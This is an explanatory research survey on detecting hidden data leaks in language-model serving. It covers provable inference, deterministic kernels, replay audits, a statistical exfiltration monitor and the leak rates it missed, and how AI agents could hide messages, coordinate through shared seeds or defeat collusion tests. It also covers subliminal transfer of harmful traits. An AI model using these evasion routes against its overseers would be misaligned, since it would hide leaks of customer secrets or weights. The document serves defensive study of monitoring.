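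Sable does cover sampling. The provider proves that each token follows from a seed fixed in advance, and that the response stopped where it should have. Checking the random draw adds no measurable time, because nearly all the work goes into proving the model's computation. Sable also avoids benign mismatches by replacing the model's ordinary arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so the seed determines every token and no branching points remain. But the provider has to serve this modified model. In Solberg's tests, the modified model's most likely token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, though for the two newer models tested, scores on two standard benchmarks were within 1.7 points of the original's.

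Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, which a company may want to protect from theft. For now, the system suits auditors of open models.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as progress towards letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and that each proof is about 19 megabytes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

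However, FlashProve doesn't check sampling. By default, a proof covers only one token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored response, but it accepts tokens other than the most likely one. A response that someone has cut short also passes. The system therefore leaves much the same room for hidden messages as activation fingerprints do, although it gives far stronger evidence about which model ran.

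*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to cover random sampling without changing how the provider serves the model or revealing the weights. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of processor time, and part of the argument that the proof reveals nothing is still open.

Other researchers reduce the computation needed by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while a lighter protocol committed to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds. The lighter protocol's proofs then reveal only the values along one path through the network, so they are spot checks rather than complete proofs.

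A provider wouldn't have to prove every response either. If it first committed to all its responses and an auditor then demanded proofs for one in 1,000, a 50-fold overhead would add about 5% to the computing bill. As with replay, this sample would probably expose a large theft but miss a single short message.

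## Leaks that fit within numerical noise

Replay exposes a sender who ignores the seed, but an auditor can't treat every mismatch as a signal, because numerical noise causes some mismatches on honest servers too. A sender who deviates no more often than an honest server, and in the same places, may go unnoticed. A company can respond by removing the noise or by combining weak evidence from many responses, and researchers made progress on both in 2026.

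### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In a format with three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The result therefore depends on the order of addition. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals when added in random orders.

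Every logit depends on many long sums, which a graphics processor splits among its cores. The software that runs a language model normally combines the cores' results in a fixed order. Repeating one large matrix multiplication on the same data, for example, gives exactly the same numbers every time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, therefore rejected the popular explanation that the numerical differences come from the unpredictable order in which the cores finish.

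The order of addition changes mainly because the server's workload changes. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up each sum to suit the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but in a small one, several cores may share a sum so that none is idle. If the same requests arrived together again, the server would give the same results, but a customer can't see or control other customers' requests.

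The way a server processes a single request also affects its numerical results. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that a server groups its sums differently when it reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it reads all 150 at once. This affects replay because replay reads the whole finished response at once. Different types of processor and different serving programs also add numbers in different orders.

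Mixture-of-experts models have another source of noise. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so a tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token uses. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the choice can also depend on other customers' requests, partly because each expert has limited capacity.

Rounding differences are usually too small to change a token, but they can change which one is chosen when the top two have nearly equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the next token, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York"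 and eight as "New York City", and they kept branching after that.

Rinberg and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's commercial service. The answers rarely diverged, and only at a small number of positions.

### Software that removes the noise

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The new kernels also slowed the server, which took 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short responses from a smaller model.

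vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program, have since added deterministic modes based on this approach. Reported costs vary widely with the software and the workload. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%, while *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels reduced the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output slowed a batch of 11 requests by 56%. The paper suggests that this cost may be why people use deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification.

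By November 2026 the slowdown from deterministic inference had fallen sharply. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already give the same result in any batch, and that results vary because of the software that chooses among them. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. Detent's figures apply only when the operator has tuned it for the traffic it receives. With settings meant for a different kind of traffic, it could take up to four times as long as with the right ones.

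Detent also works with random sampling. Xin and colleagues generated 512 responses at temperature 1 with each of three models, and every response was bit-for-bit identical when they repeated it with the same seed in a different batch. In SGLang's deterministic mode, by contrast, the seeded responses changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used greedy sampling or top-p filtering.

A configuration that is deterministic for one model may not be for another. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) compared complete sets of logits from repeated runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations tested in vLLM and SGLang matched every time. With Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. The test closest to replay compared Gemma's logits from token-by-token generation with its logits from reading the same text in one pass. The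 best configuration matched in 192 of 384 cases, and the others in five or fewer. Comparing logits is much stricter than comparing tokens, because one differing digit in one logit counts as a failure.

Qin and colleagues built a serving program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that a request's logits don't depend on what else the server is doing. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and it generated tokens faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's. The proof assumes that the compiler is sound, which is the kind of assumption Ken Thompson warned about in his lecture.

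If a server and its verifier should agree exactly, a single mismatch shows that something went wrong. But Detent's guarantee holds only for a fixed model, processor type, number of processors, software version and settings. The verification server would have to copy all of these, whereas Rinberg and colleagues wanted it to be simple and separate from the main system. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary wherever operators mix types of hardware or software.

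Making only some responses deterministic would save money, but an auditor who picks responses unpredictably after the fact needs all of them to be reproducible. *LLM-42* proposes this selective approach, which generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a fixed order of addition and redoes any that differ. When Xin and colleagues required every response to be deterministic on a small Llama model, their version of LLM-42 took four to five times as long as Detent.

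Rinberg and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that needs no new kernels. When several tokens are nearly tied, an honest server could choose among them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, so the verifier could predict the choice. This would leave fewer open choices, but probably some, since two computers could still differ on whether two tokens are close enough to count as tied.

Determinism can also help companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Small numerical differences between these two stages can ruin the training. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, a model's average score fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with standard software, while a run with Detent reached 0.84. Qin and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the training software for its V4 model. Deterministic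 serving may therefore spread even if few companies worry about leaks.

### How often honest responses mismatch

Until then, an auditor has to tell numerical noise from deliberate deviation. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, an October 2026 workshop paper, Ines Ortega-Fernandez, Mateusz Kowalczyk and Keri Warr measured this noise by replaying 250 honest responses from each of four open models, including two mixture-of-experts models.

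| Model | Type | Tokens that mismatched | Responses with a mismatch | Mismatches per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

Flagging every response with a mismatch would therefore be useless. Auditors can learn more from the gap between the two leading tokens at each mismatch. Among honest tokens, 10% to 40% mismatched where the gap was smallest, depending on the model, but fewer than one in 1,000 did where it was widest. A mismatch at a wide gap is therefore hard to blame on rounding.

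Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore recorded up to seven events for each response, one for each threshold that the gap exceeded at any mismatched position. The lowest threshold was zero. For each model, they used 125 honest responses to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate how often honest traffic triggers each event. They deliberately chose high estimates, which makes detection slower but false alarms rarer.

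The measured rates may not apply to a busy service. The experiment processed requests one at a time, so it left out the changing batch sizes that Thinking Machines Lab identified as the main cause of disagreement. A company would have to measure the noise on its own servers under normal load.

### A running total of evidence

A monitor that checks every response has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest server would have a 92% chance of setting off at least one alarm in 250 responses. The auditor could decide in advance to test only once, after 250 responses, but a fast leak would then go unnoticed until that test.

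An e-process avoids this choice. It is a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and changes after every response, and the auditor can look at it at any time without raising the overall false-alarm rate. For a single event, the rule is

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ · (A − q)]

where A is 1 if the response triggered the event and 0 if it didn't, q is the rate at which honest responses trigger it, and λ is the size of the bet against the server's honesty.

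Suppose honest responses trigger the event 10% of the time and the bet is fixed at 2. A response with the event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.9, or 2.8, and a response without it multiplies the evidence by 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8. Five events in a row bring the total to about 172, and a sixth brings it to about 482, past the alarm level of 200 that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used.

For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. The total usually shrinks, because ten responses with one event among them multiply it by about 0.38. If a sender raises the event rate to 50%, the total passes 200 in about 13 responses. At a rate of 20%, this takes close to 200 responses, so a sender who stays near the honest rate can remain hidden for a long time.

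The guarantee comes from a result that Jean Ville proved in 1939. A gambler who starts with one coin, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 coins. An honest server therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of ever setting off the alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the possibility that they underestimated the honest rates, for a total of at most 1%.

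Their monitor sets each bet using only earlier responses. It bets nothing while events are no more frequent than in honest traffic, and it never lets one response cut the evidence by more than half. It keeps a separate total for each of the seven thresholds and raises the alarm when their average reaches 200. This way, the auditor doesn't have to guess whether a sender will cause many mismatches at narrow gaps or a few at wide ones.

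### What the monitor caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on two kinds of sender. One didn't know the seed, so it couldn't tell where honest mismatches were likely. The other knew the seed and could make its deviations look more like rounding. For each setting, the researchers assembled 1,000 streams of 250 responses by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 test responses.

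The monitor detected the sender without the seed in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It never raised an alarm on honest traffic. Its results against the sender with the seed were mixed. The table gives the leak rate in bits per token, followed by the share of streams in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 responses.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
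|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits: 0% | 0.018 bits: 46% | 0.036 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits: 6% | 0.026 bits: 100% | 0.047 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits: 0% | 0.017 bits: 0% | 0.030 bits: 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits: 0% | 0.024 bits: 0% | 0.046 bits: 2% |

The monitor did worst on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest responses have more mismatches at wide gaps and so make a sender's mismatches harder to detect. Changes in the choice of experts could explain this, but four models are too few to show that the design is responsible. The sender without the seed leaked an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, several times as much as the sender with it, so the results don't isolate the advantage of knowing the seed. They do support keeping the random numbers away from the main server, for example in an isolated sampler.

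The receiver in these tests also needed the service to report the probabilities of likely tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's main interface doesn't offer them and that Google is phasing them out for recent Gemini models. They expect that withholding the probabilities would slow a leak but not stop it.

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the monitor. A new processor type, a software update or a change in what customers ask could raise the event rate without any leak. A receiver who is also a customer could change the prompts on purpose. The setup traffic must also come from a time when the server was certainly not leaking data. If an intruder was already leaking data then, the monitor's baseline would include the deviations caused by the leak.

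A company can group responses by customer or by machine to catch different kinds of intruder, but each group needs its own monitor, and more monitors mean more false alarms. If 1,000 monitors each have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the company could see up to ten false alarms on average even if none of its servers were leaking data.

### Why the token classifier did badly

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared their monitor with Rinberg and colleagues' classifier, which labels a token dangerous if it fits the seed poorly and ranks low among the model's raw scores. They applied the classifier with a rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule never detected the sender who lacked the seed, yet it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest streams.

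The classifier missed the sender because the sender used only tokens that the model already ranked highly. It labeled many of these tokens suspicious but none dangerous. But honest sampling sometimes picks a low-ranked token, and a rounding difference there can produce a token that the classifier labels dangerous. Even if this happened in only one response in 20, a stream of 250 responses would almost certainly include at least one such token.

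The comparison shows that the alarm rule was bad, not that the classifier was. Rinberg and colleagues designed the three classes to limit how much information each accepted token could carry. They wrote that there is "no universally correct aggregation rule" for combining tokens, because a defender doesn't know how an intruder will spread a leak, and they left the choice to each company's security team. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they had to supply a rule themselves, and they picked a simple one. A rule that counted suspicious tokens over many responses might have caught the same sender, but they didn't test one.

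### Slow leaks and small secrets

Whether a leak of a few hundredths of a bit per token matters depends on what the sender wants to steal. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of weight theft. A fast theft ends before anyone can react, for example when 10,000 hacked servers each send a ten-thousandth of the model. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to intervene. By the time a theft that takes months or years is complete, the model may no longer be valuable. The 200-fold slowdown they report for replay is meant to make theft take months or years.

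This defence works for weights because they are very large, lose value with time and are of little use in small pieces. A password, an encryption key or a fact about a customer has none of these properties. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that the leaks their monitor missed might be slow enough to delay the theft of a model, but that this slowness wouldn't protect small secrets.

Schroeder de Witt makes a more general argument in a June 2026 note. Lampson's confinement problem led security researchers to measure leaks in bits. Limiting the number of bits also limits the damage if the leaking program has no basis for choosing one part of the data over another. Such a program might leak an arbitrary fragment of a customer's financial records, but a sender that understands the records could choose to leak the credit score.

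The argument holds only if the channel can carry at least a little information, the data contains a short fact whose disclosure would do great harm, the sender can recognise that fact, and the receiver knows which fact the signal refers to. Under these conditions, the signal only has to give the answer, which may be yes or no. Cutting the channel's capacity by a factor of 200 does not prevent the worst outcome if the remaining capacity is enough for that answer.

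Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as ordinary data compression, with the shared understanding serving as a codebook, but says that his concern is how the sender decides what to keep. He also acknowledges that researchers in the field of quantitative information flow already measure leaks by what an adversary gains from them. In their models, the analyst usually specifies in advance what counts as a gain, whereas his sender and receiver can pick the most damaging fact themselves.

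According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits does limit harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The sender isn't strategic, so it doesn't select information for the damage it would do.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
3. The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

A human intruder with an outside partner does not meet the first two conditions. The intruder can search the server for its most valuable secret, and the two can agree before the break-in on what a signal will mean. For this kind of sender, the argument is hard to dispute and needs no assumptions about how AI systems behave.

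That leaves the third condition. Ordinary limits on leakage can satisfy it when the harm is spread over many bits, as with model weights, but it is much harder to satisfy for a single fact. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of 1 bit if it is true of half of all customers, but only about 0.08 bits if it is true of one in 100. A limit on capacity therefore protects a rare diagnosis less well than a common one, even though revealing the rare one may do more harm. The limit must also cover everything the sender will ever transmit, which a cap on bits per token doesn't do because the total keeps growing with the traffic.

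The third condition may be too weak as stated. A channel with less capacity than the entropy of a fact can't convey it reliably, but it can still change the receiver's estimate of how likely the fact is. An insurer who learns that a customer's risk of a disease is 30% rather than 1% might refuse cover without being certain. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the fact.

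The second condition is more open to dispute when the sender and receiver are AI agents that have never been in contact. Schroeder de Witt relies on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating because they stand out. For example, two strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main railway station. He cites several studies in which language models coordinated well in such games. Other early work suggests that the models' success depends on repeated contact and shared materials.

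None of this evidence directly tests whether two agents would pick the same damaging fact out of a confidential record. A large record contains many candidates, and a receiver learns little from a "yes" without knowing which person or fact it concerns. Without prior agreement, the sender would have to send more bits to identify them, much as the Soviet sensor needed ten bits to identify its silo. Schroeder de Witt's one-bit case is therefore the extreme, as he presents it.

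His claim that defenders can't remove the channel also depends on the setting. He argues that outsiders generally can't predict the conventions AI agents learn, but an auditor who can replay responses doesn't need to. The argument still applies to the noise that remains when the replay is inexact, to responses nobody replays, and to other channels such as timing.

Schroeder de Witt expects more capable AI to widen the gap between the number of bits a channel carries and the harm they can do. He thinks better monitors will mainly help defenders find and narrow channels, while better agents will do more damage with whatever channel remains. Some tests may also stop working. For example, an overseer can pose as an agent's accomplice to see whether it responds, but not if the agents can verify each other's identity. He supports these predictions with reasoning rather than measurements. Replay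 is a partial exception to them because it doesn't require the auditor to understand a hidden message or impersonate anyone.

He concludes that designers should limit the damage a leak could do as well as its size, but admits it is unclear how to control what agents know in common. A company can protect the secrets on its own servers more directly. It can keep encryption keys off the machines that generate text, or replace them so often that a stolen key soon stops working. It can't replace a customer's diagnosis, so the only comparable protection is to keep the diagnosis off any server that doesn't need it.

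## Whether the model itself could be the sender

An intruder or a deployer needs control of the server to hide messages in a model's responses. Schroeder de Witt's strategic agents raise the possibility that the language model could hide them on its own. The usual division of labour seems to rule this out, at least for messages in the random draws. A sender has to choose among several acceptable outputs, but the serving software makes that choice, using a random number that the model never receives.

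The argument is sound for a model that only supplies probabilities, but it would fail if the model could predict the random numbers. It would be irrelevant if the weights made one token so likely that the draw hardly mattered, or if the model ran its own sampling software.

### Predicting the draws

Neural networks can learn to predict simple pseudorandom generators. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) describes experiments with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each generator multiplied the previous number by one constant, added another and kept the remainder after division by a third, the modulus. With a fixed modulus of up to 2^32, the networks could continue sequences whose other two constants were not in the training data.

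Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, turned to a harder family, which scrambles its internal state before each output. The number of outputs a network had to see before it reached 90% accuracy grew with the modulus m, roughly as

n = ½ · √m

For the largest generator they tried, with m = 2^22, this gives 1,024 outputs. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, belongs to the same family but has a 128-bit state. If the trend held, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs. The generator's structure also affects the difficulty. The Mersenne Twister has a far larger state but a simpler structure, and *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy for transformers trained on shortened versions of its output.

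These networks were all trained specifically for the task and received the generator's numbers directly. A language model receives only its earlier tokens, which reveal much less about the draws. Mächtle and colleagues recovered seeds from text, but with a separate program that searched billions of values. None of this work shows a language model predicting the draws behind its own text, so this ability remains conjecture. A deployer can guard against such prediction with secret seeds and a cryptographically secure generator.

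Even a correct prediction wouldn't let the model pick a token directly, because the weights produce only scores. The model would also have to change the probabilities.

### Shaping the probabilities

A model can convey information without controlling the draw if its probabilities depend on that information. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, and two words, A and B, would both fit the sentence. If the weights give A a probability of 90% when the fact is true and 10% when it is false, a reader who knows this can make a good guess. The information the token carries is

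I(M; X) = H(X) − H(X | M)

where M is the fact and X the token. Here H(X) is 1 bit. The draw leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty even for someone who knows the fact, so the token carries about 0.53 bits. It would carry a full bit if the probabilities were 100% and 0%, and nothing if they were the same in both cases.

A tampered server can use the entropy of the sampling draw to carry a message, but the same entropy adds noise to any message from the model itself. If the model's choices were fully predictable, its message would come through just as well at temperature zero, so the covert channel would be in the text rather than in the sampling randomness.

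Public evidence that models develop such codes is thin. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) mentions earlier research on hidden communication that emerged from optimisation rather than human design. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026), a model reliably followed a code carried by a single letter, but the researchers had told it to use the code and had scripted the other speaker. They also tested only one model in one kind of simulated market. The experiment shows that a model can act on a hidden signal, but it did not test whether a model would invent one.

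It is therefore conjecture that ordinary training has given any deployed model such a habit. A person could also plant the habit, for example by tampering with the random numbers used in training. The weights would then carry the message, but the person would have arranged it.

### Running other software

Many models now work as agents that run programs and use other tools as well as write text. An agent that can run code can run a sampler and choose its random numbers, which gives it control that normally only the deployer has.

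*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents set up hidden channels when asked to, but had trouble agreeing on every detail without prior contact. *Despite Instructions* (2026) also reports agents improvising such channels. This is public evidence that agents have the ability, but whether they use it unasked in ordinary use is a separate question.

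Replaying the main server's draws wouldn't settle the question, because the relevant choices would have happened in another program. An auditor would need a record of the code the agent ran, the random numbers it used and the results it got back. A company that logs only the agent's messages has none of these records.

### Why replay misses a message in the weights

In a footnote, Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme protects against malicious serving software, but not against a model that reveals its weights as "intended behavior". Replay wouldn't detect such a model because the verification server uses the same weights as the original server. If the weights make word A more likely when the prompt mentions a certain diagnosis, they do so on both servers. The tokens match, and the response passes with its message intact. Removing numerical noise wouldn't help, because a fully deterministic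 server would still reproduce the message.

The leakage limits that Rinberg and colleagues derive have the same problem. They restrict how far a server can depart from the model's honest output, but the weights define which output is honest. Activation fingerprints and cryptographic proofs don't solve this problem either, since they confirm that particular weights ran, not that those weights are harmless.

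A customer's data may be a more realistic target for this kind of leak than the model's weights, whose theft the footnote discusses, because the model receives the documents in its prompt as text. It normally doesn't receive its weights that way, though it computes with them.

An auditor could compare the responses with those of a different model, but would lose the exact comparison that makes replay useful, because two honest models also give different probabilities. The auditor could also reword the responses, which can damage a hidden message even if nobody has found it. According to *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, earlier work showed that the entropy of a text's meaning limits how much of a message can survive ideal rewording. Such rewording would remove a message hidden in the choice between "glad" and "happy", but a message hidden in the choice of which facts to mention could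 survive.

### Accusing a server and accusing a model

Sampling software must choose each token by an exact rule. If a token breaks that rule by more than numerical noise can explain, an auditor can show, without decoding a message, that something on the server went wrong. This works only if the auditor can trust the logs and the seeds.

This evidence still doesn't show who is responsible. Rinberg and colleagues present their check as a way to find bugs as well as attacks, and an intruder's tampering would look much the same as the deployer's. To accuse the deployer of deliberate leaking, an auditor would need more evidence, such as a key in the company's code or a record of who changed the sampler. In the Juniper case, investigators could see which constant had changed but could not be sure who was behind it.

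A model has no comparable rule. Schroeder de Witt argues that learned agents generally lack a complete specification of correct behaviour. Training can also produce any of several equally good conventions, and an outsider who can't repeat the training can't tell which one the agent should have learned. An auditor therefore can't identify a single token as wrong.

An auditor could look for evidence that the model is the sender by changing only the confidential fact in a prompt and checking whether the wording of an unrelated answer changes. Replay would help by showing that the serving software had not tampered with the sampling. But even a consistent change could have an innocent explanation. A model might write more gently to someone who has just mentioned a serious illness, without encoding a message for anyone.

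Evidence that another party acts on the wording would be stronger. The test in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* can detect a code that a partner follows, but agents could defeat it by authenticating their messages so they can recognise substitutes. The researchers didn't test agents that did this.

To show that a model hid a message deliberately, an auditor would also want evidence of how it chose the wording. Companies commonly use one AI system to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. An accusation against a model may therefore become harder to prove. But it would have wider consequences, because every server running the same weights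 could have the same fault.

### Acting alike without communicating

Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt and seed will give the same answer, apart from numerical noise. They agree without communicating because their inputs are the same, though someone who saw only the answers might suspect that they had been in contact.

An auditor can't distinguish this from communication using statistics alone. In the four-token example, one copy's token reveals the other's exactly, so the two tokens share 1.75 bits of information. This measures how well one token predicts the other, not whether one copy influenced the other. To test for influence, the auditor has to intervene, for example by giving one copy a different fact and checking whether the other's answer changes. The answer won't change if a shared seed is the only link between the copies.

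Giving two copies of the model independent seeds removes the agreement caused by shared random draws. Someone who knows the token probabilities then learns nothing more about one copy's token by seeing the other's. But if the model gives one token a probability of 99%, the copies still match at least 98% of the time, and at temperature zero the seeds make no difference.

This matters when a company uses one copy of a model to check another. Suppose the reviewing copy misses a certain fault 10% of the time because of sampling randomness. Two reviews with independent seeds would both miss it 1% of the time, but with the same prompt and seed they would both miss it 10% of the time. If the model's weights make it miss the fault every time, a second copy won't help under any seed.

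Two servers that keep vLLM's default start from the same seed, although different traffic may soon make their draws differ. Independent seeds don't prevent replay if the log records the seed for each response.

### When a shared signal coordinates action

Shared randomness can also help copies coordinate on different actions. The game theorist Robert Aumann described this idea, now called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. A driver who waits gains 0, and a driver who goes while the other waits gains 1. If both go, they crash and each loses 10.

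Without a signal, in the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each goes with probability 1/11. A driver who goes then gains an average of (10/11) × 1 − (1/11) × 10 = 0, the same as from waiting. They crash in an average of one in 121 meetings. A traffic light that picks one driver by a fair coin toss prevents the crashes and gives each driver an average gain of 0.5. Neither has a reason to disobey, since going on red causes a crash and waiting on green gives up a gain of 1.

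In general, a signal recommends action a to one player and b to the other with probability P(a, b). The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if, for every a and every alternative a′,

Σ_b P(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

and the same holds for the other player. Here u is the first player's gain. The condition means that nobody can do better on average by ignoring a recommendation while the other player follows theirs. Each player may see only their own.

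In his argument about strategic confinement, Schroeder de Witt takes an idea he traces to Aumann, that a small signal can select among many joint outcomes, and applies it to leaks. He notes that game theorists usually take such signals for granted and don't ask whether a monitor could detect or remove them.

A shared seed could coordinate two copies of a model the way a traffic light coordinates drivers. If two copies with the same prompt and seed each begin by writing "heads" or "tails" at random, they will write the same word, and each could then act on it. But a randomly generated seed contains no confidential data and conveys nothing that one copy knows to the other, so it is not a covert message between them.

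If someone chose the seed to steer both copies, that person would be sending them a signal, even though the copies still wouldn't be communicating with each other. A shared random seed can also cause trouble when an overseer has assumed that the copies act independently. It would allow hidden coordination without a hidden message, so a ban on messages wouldn't prevent it.

Independent seeds would remove this signal. The copies could still coordinate on something else they both receive, such as the date, or on a tendency that comes from their shared weights.

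### Traits that pass through training data

Information can also pass between models during training. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. Despite the similar name, it works differently from Simmons's subliminal channel.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any response that contained more than numbers and basic punctuation, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such shift.

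Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained another teacher to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

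Part of the explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved from that starting point by a small amount Δ. For any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's change is

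Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change or, in rare cases, at right angles to it. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

The trait passes without a sender having to choose a code and without the student reading a message. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, the trait never passed. It also generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues contrast this kind of transfer with steganography, in which someone deliberately hides information.

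Subliminal learning doesn't depend on random draws, so independent seeds wouldn't prevent it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a measure of hidden transfer fell only from 0.55 to 0.51 when the student learned from the teacher's most likely tokens instead of its full probabilities. Replay wouldn't expose subliminal learning either, because the teacher's outputs follow correctly from its weights.

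Researchers still disagree about when the effect occurs. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found that a teacher and student don't need closely matched starting weights, though their evidence comes from small image classifiers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small add-on to the weights. That paper focuses on open models because Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't require LoRA, but it covers only a single small training step, so it can't show how strong the effect should be in a fully trained language model.
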